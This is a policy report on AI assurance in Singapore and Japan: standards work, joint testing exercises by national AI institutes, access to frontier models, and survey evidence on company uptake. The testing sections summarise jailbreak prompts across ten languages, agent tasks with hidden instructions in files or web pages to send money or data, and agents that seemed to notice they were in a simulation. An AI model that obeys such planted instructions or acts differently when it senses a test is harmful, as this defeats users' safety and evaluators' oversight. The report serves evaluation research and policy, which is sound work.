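Countries can agree on a common standard through SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. National delegations propose standards, comment on drafts and vote.

Much of Japan's work on SC 42 is routine. In fiscal 2025 J-AISI took part in the committee's general meetings in India and Australia. At home, its staff served as secretaries for SC 42 matters and for two of the committee's groups, and coordinated Japan's review of the texts up for a vote. They also chaired the committees that drafted Japanese editions of two more standards, ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing the impact of an AI system on people, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under 42001. Each drafting committee met six times. The Japanese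 editions may matter as much as anything the delegation says abroad, because a standard that few Japanese auditors can read comfortably won't be used much in Japan.

The draft most relevant to Japan's own plans is ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for conformity assessment of AI systems. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI is to study a certification scheme for AI systems in fiscal 2026, with the scheme to follow by fiscal 2028. If the scheme follows the international framework, a buyer in Germany is more likely to recognize a Japanese certificate. Japan may have to change its scheme if it finishes before the standard does and the final standard turns out differently.

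Standards that Japan itself initiates will take longer. Under the same roadmap, Japan is to discuss them domestically during fiscal 2026 and propose them internationally by fiscal 2028. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to develop them with AIST, whose research on people working alongside machines would be a natural starting point.

Singapore is already sponsoring a proposed standard for benchmarking and red teaming. It was also due to host the committee's general meeting in spring 2026. Hosting brings no extra votes, but it lets officials show delegates the toolkits and introduce them to companies that have used them. Singapore's experience is a better argument, because it can tell the committee where 17 pairs of companies and testers had difficulty, which few other delegations can do.

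A testing standard would settle some questions that mappings leave open. It could require testers to report how many prompts they used, how they chose them and how often people checked the judge model. It probably shouldn't contain the test questions themselves, because international standards often take years to finish and attackers would be using new methods by then.

### Singapore and the ASEAN guides

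Singapore has more influence in Southeast Asia. It chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose other members include much poorer countries such as Laos. ASEAN issued a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary, like Singapore's frameworks.

IMDA and Japan's communications ministry are leading a project to map the Hiroshima code to the expanded ASEAN guide, as the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's action plan sets out. This is the clearest case of the two governments working together on compatibility. If the mapping is good, a Japanese supplier that has filed a Hiroshima report could reuse parts of it for a customer in Malaysia, and a Malaysian company could see what a Japanese buyer is likely to want to know.

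The project gives Japan's code a route into Southeast Asia through a text that governments there have already accepted. It also gives Singapore, which isn't in the G7, a say in how people in the region read a G7 document. But both texts are voluntary, so the mapping will save companies little paperwork unless buyers or regulators in the region begin to ask for evidence under the ASEAN guide.

### Proposals, adopted texts and texts in use

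Governments tend to announce a proposal, an agreed text and a widely used text in much the same tone. The differences are large:

| Text | Stage | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Adopted by the G7 in 2023 | 25 company reports in the first round and 35 in the latest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Adopted, with a Japanese edition since 2025 | Certificates in both countries |
| ASEAN guides | Adopted in 2024 and 2025 | No count of companies that follow them |
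| Japanese editions of ISO/IEC 42005 and 42006 | Drafts ready by March 2026 | Too early |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | In development | None yet |
| Singapore's standard for benchmarking and red teaming | Proposed, with Singapore as sponsor | None yet |
| Mapping of the Hiroshima code to the ASEAN guide | Planned in March 2026 | None yet |
| J-AISI's standard mapping procedure | Proposed | None yet |

Only the first two rows have much evidence of use, and neither a Hiroshima report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an outside test of the chatbot. The standard that Singapore is sponsoring would be the first on the list to deal directly with how to run such a test.

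## Joint testing between countries and access to frontier models

National institutes can run the same test and compare results before an international standard exists. This was one purpose of the International Network, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the launch also brought a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. UK AISI lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

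Countries that coordinate well should use the same methods, share their results and sometimes change their decisions because of those results. The Network has made most of its progress on methods. It organised three joint testing exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. Six of the seven main models tested were open models that anyone can download, so the institutes could test them without asking the developers for access.

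### One model and three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in October and November 2024, with comments from other members. Japan was not among the leaders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group then called itself, reports that the three teams met weekly and tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to see how closely their scores would agree, and they knew that the public benchmarks they had chosen were too easy to reveal much about the model.

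| Institute | School maths problems, correct answers | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

For the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's responses. If a model reaches the limit halfway through a calculation, it gets no credit for a problem it could have solved. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so the correction to Singapore's score was equivalent to about 83 problems.

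The difference in reading scores has another cause, the teams' prompts. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. The other two teams gave only basic instructions, and the British team gave no examples. The reading scores are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of the model's words that are right, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model found. If the correct answer is "Marina Bay" and the model replies "near Marina Bay", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 0.8.

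Debugging can't remove this gap because nobody made a mistake. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which is what a government needs to know to judge whether it is dangerous. The British score may be closer to what a casual user gets. An official who sees only "77.5%" can't tell which one the testers were trying to measure.

The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The Network concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

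### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise used those native speakers, and every member except the United States took part. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's final report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, came out in June 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reissued it as a paper under the same title.

The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Forty-eight of the prompts came from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese safety dataset. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, though they used only part of the set for some languages.

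Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot. A judge model marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language marked it too. If the judge model and the human reviewers disagreed, the human verdict counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model got which score.

The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models were weakest on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

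The findings about the judge matter more to anyone who uses an automatic testing tool:

| Language | Replies on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili | 5% or less |

The judge's most common error was to accept replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one test, the user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the laboratory would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the details would help someone test the man's DNA.

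A disagreement rate of 19% is about as large as the failure rate the judge is supposed to measure, which averaged 15% for one model and 26% for the other. Suppose 15 of 100 Japanese replies are unacceptable, and the judge wrongly passes 12 of them and wrongly fails 7 good ones. It would report that 90% are acceptable, which is close to the true 85%, even though it missed four out of five unacceptable replies.

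Moonshot and aisev, J-AISI's own tool, both rely on judge models, so this finding is a warning to their users. The institutes used only one judge, reported a single run and had few annotators per language, so other judges may not err this often in Japanese.

Translation also caused errors. Canada's annotators found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016 and a model that helped would have done nothing wrong.

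Accounts differ on who led the project. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary for the Paris summit in February, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, as does the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The final report credits only Singapore, and its account of the work supports this. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the annotation guide and analysed the results. Japan annotated the Japanese replies and repeated the Japanese test on its own system. It is fair to call Japan a joint leader of the project but not of the testing.

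### Agents that fail for different reasons

In the third exercise, in mid-2025, the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did its job and ignored the instruction. A third kind was harmless but easy to mishandle. For example, the user asked the agent to post messages from a file, and one of them contained a password.

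A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller open model averaged 23%. These scores are far below those for chat in the second exercise, but not every failure means that the agent did something dangerous. An agent could fail by leaking a password, but also by being unable to use its tools on a harmless task. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed for this second reason.

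The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so modest differences between languages could be due to chance. In at least seven English cases, the agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation. In one, it invented personal details for a false US Social Security application while advising people to use "such simulations" responsibly.

Two judge models also graded the agents. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin. They treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In some cases, a judge also passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the humans counted as partly carrying out the task.

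Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. Two open models attempted 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, ten times each. The teams then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference.

Some of the findings could save an institute money. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts added little. A single attempt would have been too few, because each model's results on about half of the easier benchmark's puzzles varied between attempts. One model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance barely improved its score.

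Neither Singapore nor Japan appears among the institutes that ran or analysed this part, which came closest to testing the dangerous capabilities that worry governments in frontier models. Japan contributed to the exercise mainly by annotating the Japanese tasks and helping to check Singapore's English annotations.

### Agreement on how to test

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" but fits the joint exercises, which were mainly experiments in measurement.

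In February 2026 the Network published a paper on where its members agreed about automated evaluation and which questions were still open. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the paper as a list of key practices for measuring what AI can do. The members continued this work in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The resulting guide, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July. After the introduction, it first covers how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose tests to match.

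Institutes had also begun to use each other's tools. Singapore's language tests included Japan's dataset. The British-led cybersecurity tests used an American version of one benchmark, although the United States did not take part. J-AISI planned to run aisev's automatic tests with Britain's Inspect software. Between the second and third exercises, Singapore switched from one judge model to two and stopped showing human annotators the judge's verdict alongside their marking sheet, because seeing it might influence them.

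A small institute could not easily have made these gains alone. But a common method doesn't oblige Japan to accept a British result, or set the score that should stop a release in either country.

### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore has also brought together researchers from countries that don't test together. At a conference in April 2025, scientists drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls it a living document that is open to further comments.

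A second meeting followed in May 2026. The stated purpose of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is to drive public and private investment in safety research so that the research keeps up with AI's capabilities. The people it lists include a member of J-AISI and researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. Including Chinese researchers is probably Singapore's most distinctive contribution to coordination, because the Network has no Chinese member. However, the research priorities it lists will matter only if someone funds the work, and the Consensus does not oblige any government or company to do so.

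In November and December 2024, IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge in which participants from the Asia-Pacific region looked for model failures across several languages and cultures. Their findings are harder to reproduce than the results of a fixed test.

Japan has worked more through bilateral exchanges between institutes. In October 2026, it held a two-day workshop for 30 people with South Korea, whose institute presented its red teaming of models that handle both images and text. J-AISI's guide has covered images since 2025, so the two institutes could compare their work in this area, though the workshop fell well short of a joint evaluation.

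### What an agreement with a developer gives

The open models in the joint exercises were convenient, but the most capable models are usually closed. An institute can test a closed model after release as a paying customer. Testing before release is more valuable because the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. The developer may also give testers a version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them.

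J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's announcement described joint work on evaluation methods and on tracking AI trends, but included no promise of access to models before release. Six months later, the Cabinet Office was still contrasting J-AISI with foreign institutes that examined frontier models before release. The memorandum may have given J-AISI useful contacts and advice, but it had not yet led to that kind of access.

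It isn't clear that IMDA's 2026 partnership with Microsoft goes any further. It should count as early access only if Microsoft has to give IMDA its models before release, with enough time and freedom to test them. Microsoft also sells software to many of the companies that IMDA wants to help, so the two can work together extensively without IMDA getting access to unreleased models.

### Britain's seventeen days

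Britain had the kind of access to frontier models that Japan would like, but events in autumn 2026 showed how easily it could lose that access. On 24 September, RIA Novosti relayed a Politico report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the United States to review the models first because their developers were American.

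The companies did not object, according to Politico's account in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the British before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The two newspaper reports are seventeen days apart, but the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter. Kelly's count suggests that Anthropic had held back one model even earlier.

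The US government interrupted the British institute's access with only a request. The institute has about 200 staff and years of experience with these developers, but it could not legally compel an American company to provide its models. Japan and Singapore have less to bargain with. They could legally require developers to submit models, but a developer could respond by launching later in Japan or not at all, and a small market like Singapore would be the easiest to skip.

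The quick reversal also suggests that early access has some political support in Washington. An ally that finds serious faults gives the developer free expert help and may catch something that American testers missed. This gives J-AISI a reason to become good at a few tests that others can't do well, such as attacks in Japanese, where both the models and the judge were weak in the second exercise.

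### The Paris Call and Japan's signature

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI, which about 50 people joined by video. Takaichi told participants that new models brought security risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon (Jiji Press, 2026, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*).

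The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and gives the International Network a role in making results comparable. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could include red-teaming methods and test results.

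Sources conflict on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the declaration was still open to others. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. But Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed.

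Japan probably signed, and Ziegler may have relied on the earlier Canadian list. The Dutch list is an official document and more recent, but there is some doubt about it because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that Canada had listed. Still, the evidence doesn't establish that Japan refused to sign. Singapore is on neither list.

The declaration would not have protected Britain's access. In it, developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary took part but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but another request from Washington could put them in the same position as in September.

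### Methods, results and decisions

Countries have coordinated much less on results and decisions than on methods. The institutes published average scores, examples and mistakes from all three exercises, which is more than companies are asked to publish in Singapore's sandbox. However, in the second and third reports, the institutes did not disclose which model got which score. This probably made it easier for them to criticise a developer's product, but it also means a bank in Osaka can't use those reports to choose a model that resists jailbreaks in Japanese.

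The joint exercises most clearly changed decisions about testing itself. Singapore corrected its maths score, added a second judge and changed how annotators worked. The reports also advise developers, for example to train models on material written in each language, but they don't record that any developer followed this advice or that any government restricted a model. These results are modest, but the exercises aimed to improve methods and mostly used models that were already public, whose release could not be delayed.

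The standard format promised in Paris would allow a more demanding test of coordination between the institutes. If J-AISI published an evaluation of a named frontier model, with its prompts, settings and a sample of graded replies, the British institute could try to reproduce the score. A developer would find it harder to dismiss a fault that two governments had found independently, and a ministry would have better grounds for delaying its use of the model.

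## Whether companies changed what they do

The joint exercises changed how national institutes test models. Most of the public evidence on the domestic programs covers early steps, such as the release of a tool or the number of organisations that signed up, rather than whether a bank in Singapore or an insurer in Tokyo now does anything it wouldn't have done without them.

### Five levels of evidence

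In the example of the bank with the leaking chatbot, the government releases a free testing tool, and the bank joins the foundation that maintains it. Later the bank runs the tool and learns that its chatbot reveals balances to anyone who claims to work at a branch. It postpones the launch and fixes the fault. Over the next year, fewer customers have their data exposed.

Each step is stronger evidence than the one before, and a program can stall at any of them. For example, the bank might join but never run the tool, or run it and launch the chatbot regardless of the results.

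| Level | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A tool exists | AI Verify, Moonshot, two starter kits, the sandbox and tester accreditation | J-AISI's guides, its aisev software and the AI Guidelines for Business |
| Companies join | More than 60 general members of the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 | More than 30 organisations in J-AISI's working group |
| Companies use it | Tests of 30 applications by May 2026; three companies came back for a second test | Task force members tried aisev; 46% of answers in a ministry survey reported using the guidelines |
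| A test changes a decision | A few product changes after tests | No case in the task force's report |
| Failures fall | Test scores stay confidential | No company's scores in the task force's report |

Even a company's own failure records can be misleading. A bank that starts monitoring its chatbot will notice leaks it used to miss, so its recorded failures may rise in the same year the chatbot becomes safer. To show that failures actually fell, someone has to run comparable tests before and after.

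### What membership and code counts measure

IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* still lists more than 60 general members for the AI Verify Foundation, the same number that The Edge Singapore reported when the Foundation started in 2023. General members at that time included Adobe, DBS, Huawei and Meta. IMDA also says that AI Verify's 2022 pilot "attracted the interest of" over 50 companies, but interest is weaker evidence than membership.

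Organisations join the AI Verify Foundation for many reasons. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, ABV says that membership reinforces its role as a "safety layer for AI", which is the service it sells. Another member is a trade association from the Philippines. In the press release announcing its membership, Zypero Intellect (2026) promoted its risk ratings for AI agents and promised to take part in joint initiatives, but mentioned no test of any product. These are legitimate reasons to join, but a member that sells safety services does not count as a company that tests its own chatbots.

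On 3 February 2026, the GitHub page for AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) had 308 stars, which are like public bookmarks, and 59 forks, which are other developers' copies. Two commercially backed testing tools already had far more stars in June 2025, with 7,226 for promptfoo and 4,587 for Nvidia's garak, according to ecosyste.ms. depscope's *aiverify-moonshot*, a page on a site that rates software packages, showed 19 downloads of Moonshot a week in May 2026.

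Download counts can understate or overstate how much companies use Moonshot. One bank might download it once and copy it to an internal server for 50 engineers. Users can also install it directly from its source code, which the count doesn't include. Another company's automated build system might download it every night without anyone reading the results. Moonshot's page lists only two open issues, perhaps because the maintainers fix bugs quickly or because too few people use the software to find more.

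If hundreds of companies were installing Moonshot before every launch, the weekly count would probably be well above 19. The figures make mass use unlikely, but they don't rule out a small number of important users.

The Japan AI Safety Institute reports who took part in its activities for aisev but gives no download figures. About 100 people attended a public meeting about the tool in February 2026, which shows interest in it but does not show that anyone used it.

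### What Japanese surveys asked

Surveys can give more direct evidence of what happens inside a company. Japan's communications ministry (総務省, 2026) asked companies about the AI Guidelines for Business in *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要*. The ministry also asked people in four countries about their employers' policies on generative AI. IPA, which hosts J-AISI, surveyed individual workers for *AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査* (IPA, 2026).

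| Survey | Who answered | Date | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, on the guidelines | 120 answers from 112 companies in five industry associations | 15 October to 7 November 2025 | How well does your organisation know the guidelines? | 81% aware |
| Ministry, on the guidelines | As above | As above | Has your department used the guidelines, or similar documents, in its AI governance work? | 46% yes |
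| IPA, on explaining AI | 2,000 people who use AI at work | 13 to 24 March 2026 | Does anyone at your workplace ask for or give explanations of AI? | 55% to 58% yes, depending on the topic |
| Ministry, on AI policies | People at companies in Japan, the United States, Germany and China | Fiscal 2025 | What is your company's policy on using generative AI? | 68.9% in Japan allow it, broadly or in limited areas |

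The 46% is the best available figure for use of the guidelines, and some respondents counted in it described changes in procedure. One company added points from the guidelines to its security risk assessment. Another has its staff read them together at the start of each development project, and a third revises its internal checklist whenever a new version comes out. Most companies that used the guidelines did so to write internal rules, share advice or sort risks, none of which requires testing a product.

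The sample is a bigger problem, because the slides don't say how many companies received the questionnaire, and people who care about AI governance are more likely to answer it. If 1,000 companies received it and none of those that ignored it had used the guidelines, the roughly 55 positive answers would represent less than 6% of the companies. The true share is probably higher, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much higher.

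The survey also can't show a trend. Awareness was 79% in October 2024, when the ministry received 80 answers from members of three associations, and 81% in 2025, when it added two more associations. One of these was the AI Governance Association, whose members are presumably more interested in the subject than most. With samples this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten points, so the two-point rise is not evidence that awareness grew. The ministry also reports that use of the guidelines increased, but the new associations could explain that too.

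IPA's survey reached people outside this group, and its results were less favourable. About 37% knew nothing about what the government and similar bodies do to reduce AI risks, and another 24% recognised only keywords. About 42% agreed that their organisation lacked proper rules and management for AI. The survey excluded civil servants, who might have known more about government policy.

The main IPA question was whether people at respondents' workplaces asked for or gave explanations about AI, such as how a system reached a decision or whether a chatbot protects confidential data. Between 55% and 58% said they did, about the same as in July 2025. In the eight months between the two surveys, Japan's AI Act took full effect, J-AISI released aisev and the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan. None of this visibly affected workplace explanations, though the period may be too short to expect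 an effect.

IPA did find that the share of people who consult information about AI, including guidelines and their employer's rules, rose by 15 to 20 points on each topic between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. Their opinion of its importance hardly changed, so IPA inferred that people looked things up because their work required it. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 survey had 1,600 respondents, few of them in their twenties, while the 2026 survey included equal numbers from each age group.

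The four-country survey mainly measures whether companies allow generative AI. The share of Japanese respondents whose company allows it rose from 49.7% to 68.9% in a year, and the share whose company had no clear policy fell from 31.8% to 20.2%. These figures do not distinguish companies that test every tool first from those that let employees paste customer records into any chatbot.

### Singapore's adoption figures

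IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* has a similar limitation. It found that the share of small and medium-sized companies using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year, according to AAP's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*. Among larger companies, the share rose from 44% to 62.5% in 2024, according to TechIntelPro.

The growth in AI adoption among larger companies came before Singapore's assurance pilot, which began in February 2025, so the pilot can't have caused it. AI Verify already existed and could have contributed, but so could ChatGPT, cheaper models and pressure from competitors. Many companies evidently adopted AI without waiting for an outside tester to approve it.

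Both governments could learn more about how tests affect companies' decisions by adding one question to their surveys: "In the past 12 months, did a test lead you to delay, change or cancel an AI product?" A follow-up could ask what the test found and who ran it. Companies might still exaggerate their answers.

### Products that changed after a test

After testing, GPT-Legal's developers added a feature that highlights the parts of a summary a lawyer should check. This is a real improvement and the clearest published example of a product change, but IMDA, which published the account, also helped run the test.

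Standard Chartered's case is less clear. Andrews quotes Mohammed Rahim, a group chief data officer at the bank, who valued the chance to compare the bank's approach with those of outside parties. The bank's application was still in its pilot stage months after the test. The test may have delayed the launch, or the bank may have planned a long pilot from the start.

Changi General Hospital's test results favoured extracting facts one at a time, but the case study doesn't establish that the hospital switched to that method. Still, the hospital and two other participants returned for a second test. They probably found the first one useful, because each test takes up their experts' time even when the tester works for free.

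In Japan, members of J-AISI's task force used aisev and asked for faster processing, for the most serious warnings to appear at the top of the results, and for a way to delete old results. J-AISI's report on the task force mentions no product that a company delayed or changed because of a score.

The lack of public accounts of tests changing companies' decisions is weak evidence that tests had no effect, because companies have little reason to publish them. A bank that said a test had stopped a launch would also be admitting that it had nearly released a chatbot that leaks account balances. Even inside a company, there may be no lasting record of how a test affected a decision. Task force members said they would need to record the test conditions and the reasons for approving or rejecting a system, but that storing and reviewing such records costs a lot.

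### Why better results may have other causes

Even if the next group of sandbox participants has much safer chatbots than other companies, the sandbox might not have caused any of the difference.

**Careful companies volunteer.** In a hypothetical group of 100 companies with chatbots, 20 are careful, and their chatbots leak data in 1% of attacks. The other 80 are less careful, and theirs leak in 5%. Ten of the careful companies join the sandbox and change nothing. Participants then have a leak rate of 1%, while the other 90 companies average about 4.6%. Simply comparing the two groups would make the sandbox appear to cut leaks by more than three quarters, although it had no effect.

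Standard Chartered had worked with IMDA before and, according to Rahim, expected the project to be well managed. A bank with the staff and confidence to invite outside testers probably already had better controls than most.

**Other rules and customers encourage the same changes.** A Singaporean bank that improves its tests in 2027 may be preparing for the financial regulator's October deadline, and a Japanese manufacturer may be responding to European law or a customer's contract. Singapore also deliberately makes its framework compatible with international ones. Derek Ho, a privacy executive at Mastercard, told Andrews that this lets companies apply one set of controls in several countries. When a control satisfies several sets of rules, nobody can tell from the control alone which set prompted it.

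**The organisation that runs the program usually reports the results.** The AI Verify Foundation counted the 30 applications in its sandbox and chose which cases to present at its own event. Singapore's own national contact point submitted the OECD database's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, which calls the pilot a "success" without citing any effect on safety. In Japan, the ministry that helped write the guidelines asked companies whether they used them, and asked those that did about the benefits and problems. A company that wants good relations with the ministry may prefer to talk about the benefits.

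The counts may be accurate, but a sponsor has more reason to count participants than to look for companies that took part and changed nothing. Outside researchers have examined the Hiroshima company reports and criticised their vague answers. To do the same for the sandbox, they would need the confidential scores, the participants' launch decisions and a comparison group of similar companies.

### A fair comparison of early and late entrants

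Singapore could create that comparison group by admitting some sandbox applicants later than others. All of them would have volunteered, so the careful companies would be in both groups. It could work like this:

1. The Foundation collects applications for several months and decides which ones meet its conditions.
2. A university team runs a short test on every eligible application and keeps the scores to itself, except that it reports dangerous faults to the company at once.
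3. A lottery assigns half of the companies to start now and the other half to start in six months.
4. After six months, before the late group starts, the university team tests every application again with new prompts of the same kind. It also asks each company whether it delayed, changed or cancelled its product, and checks the answer against internal records.
5. The team compares the two groups as the lottery drew them, including companies that dropped out.

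The sandbox limits each test to three months, so early entrants would have at least three more months to act on the results. New laws and customer demands would affect both groups over the same period. The university could publish averages without naming any company, which would protect participants about as well as the current rules do.

A lottery matters because the sandbox prefers applications that teach IMDA something new. If the Foundation admitted the most interesting ones first, early and late entrants would differ from the start. The Foundation would also have to judge novelty only once, when companies apply. Otherwise, a late entrant could lose its place because an early one had covered the same ground.

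The main difficulty is recruiting enough companies. Suppose 30% of waiting companies would change or delay a product for safety reasons anyway, and the sandbox raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 42 companies in each group, or 84 in total. The pilot and sandbox supported 30 tests in about 15 months. At that pace, recruitment would take about three and a half years, and the models would change several times during that period.

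Test scores would give an answer sooner because they measure how much each application improved. If the sandbox had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and each application's first and second scores were closely related (a correlation of 0.7), about 13 companies in each group would be enough. Singapore could recruit 26 companies in just over a year. A study of this size could miss a smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

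Some companies won't want to wait six months to test a product they are about to launch. IMDA was already considering a subsidy for testing, and it could offer late entrants a larger one. Some late entrants would hire a tester on their own while they waited. That would narrow the gap between the groups, but IMDA would also learn that those companies would have paid for a test without the program.

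The result would hold only for companies willing to apply to the sandbox, not for a start-up that has never heard of it. To learn about other companies, Japan could offer free help with aisev to a random half of a broad sample of firms that use AI, then test a chatbot from every firm in the sample a year later. Some firms would refuse the help, and it would be useful to know how many.

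## What larger states might borrow

Nobody has yet shown that Singapore's or Japan's programs made AI products safer, so a government that copies one is trusting that a sensible design will work. Most of the instruments would be cheap to copy. The table gives rough costs for a country the size of Britain, assuming testers charge £100 an hour and a public employee costs £100,000 a year.

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Hypothetical scale | Rough cost |
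|---|---|---|---|
| Paired testing | Companies and testers can't find each other, and few know how to test an application | 60 tests of 100 hours each | £600,000 |
| Tester accreditation | Buyers can't tell good testers from bad ones | 12 full-time assessors | £1.2 million a year |
| Free starter kit | Companies don't know what to test or how much | Five people adapt Singapore's guide in six months | £250,000 |
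| Tests in a local language | Ready-made tests miss local law and customs | 1,800 questions, at one hour each | £100,000 per language |
| Small institute that uses existing laboratories | A new agency takes years to build | J-AISI's early budget of ¥380 million | About £2 million a year |

The cost estimates depend on assumptions that a ministry would have to replace with its own. The estimates leave out computing and the time that companies' own experts spend on tests.

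### Pairing companies with testers

The AI Verify Foundation could bring companies and testers together quickly because Singapore is small and IMDA, its owner, had worked with some of the companies before. Some testers also worked for free, and companies knew that nobody would publish their scores.

Singapore ran 30 tests in 15 months. At the same rate per head, Britain would have run about 350. At £10,000 each, they would have cost an affordable £3.5 million but reached only a tiny share of British companies. In a large economy, paired testing is better suited to finding out what goes wrong when companies try to test, which takes far fewer pairs than checking chatbots one by one. Thirty tests in hospitals and thirty in banks could produce lessons for every hospital and bank in the country.

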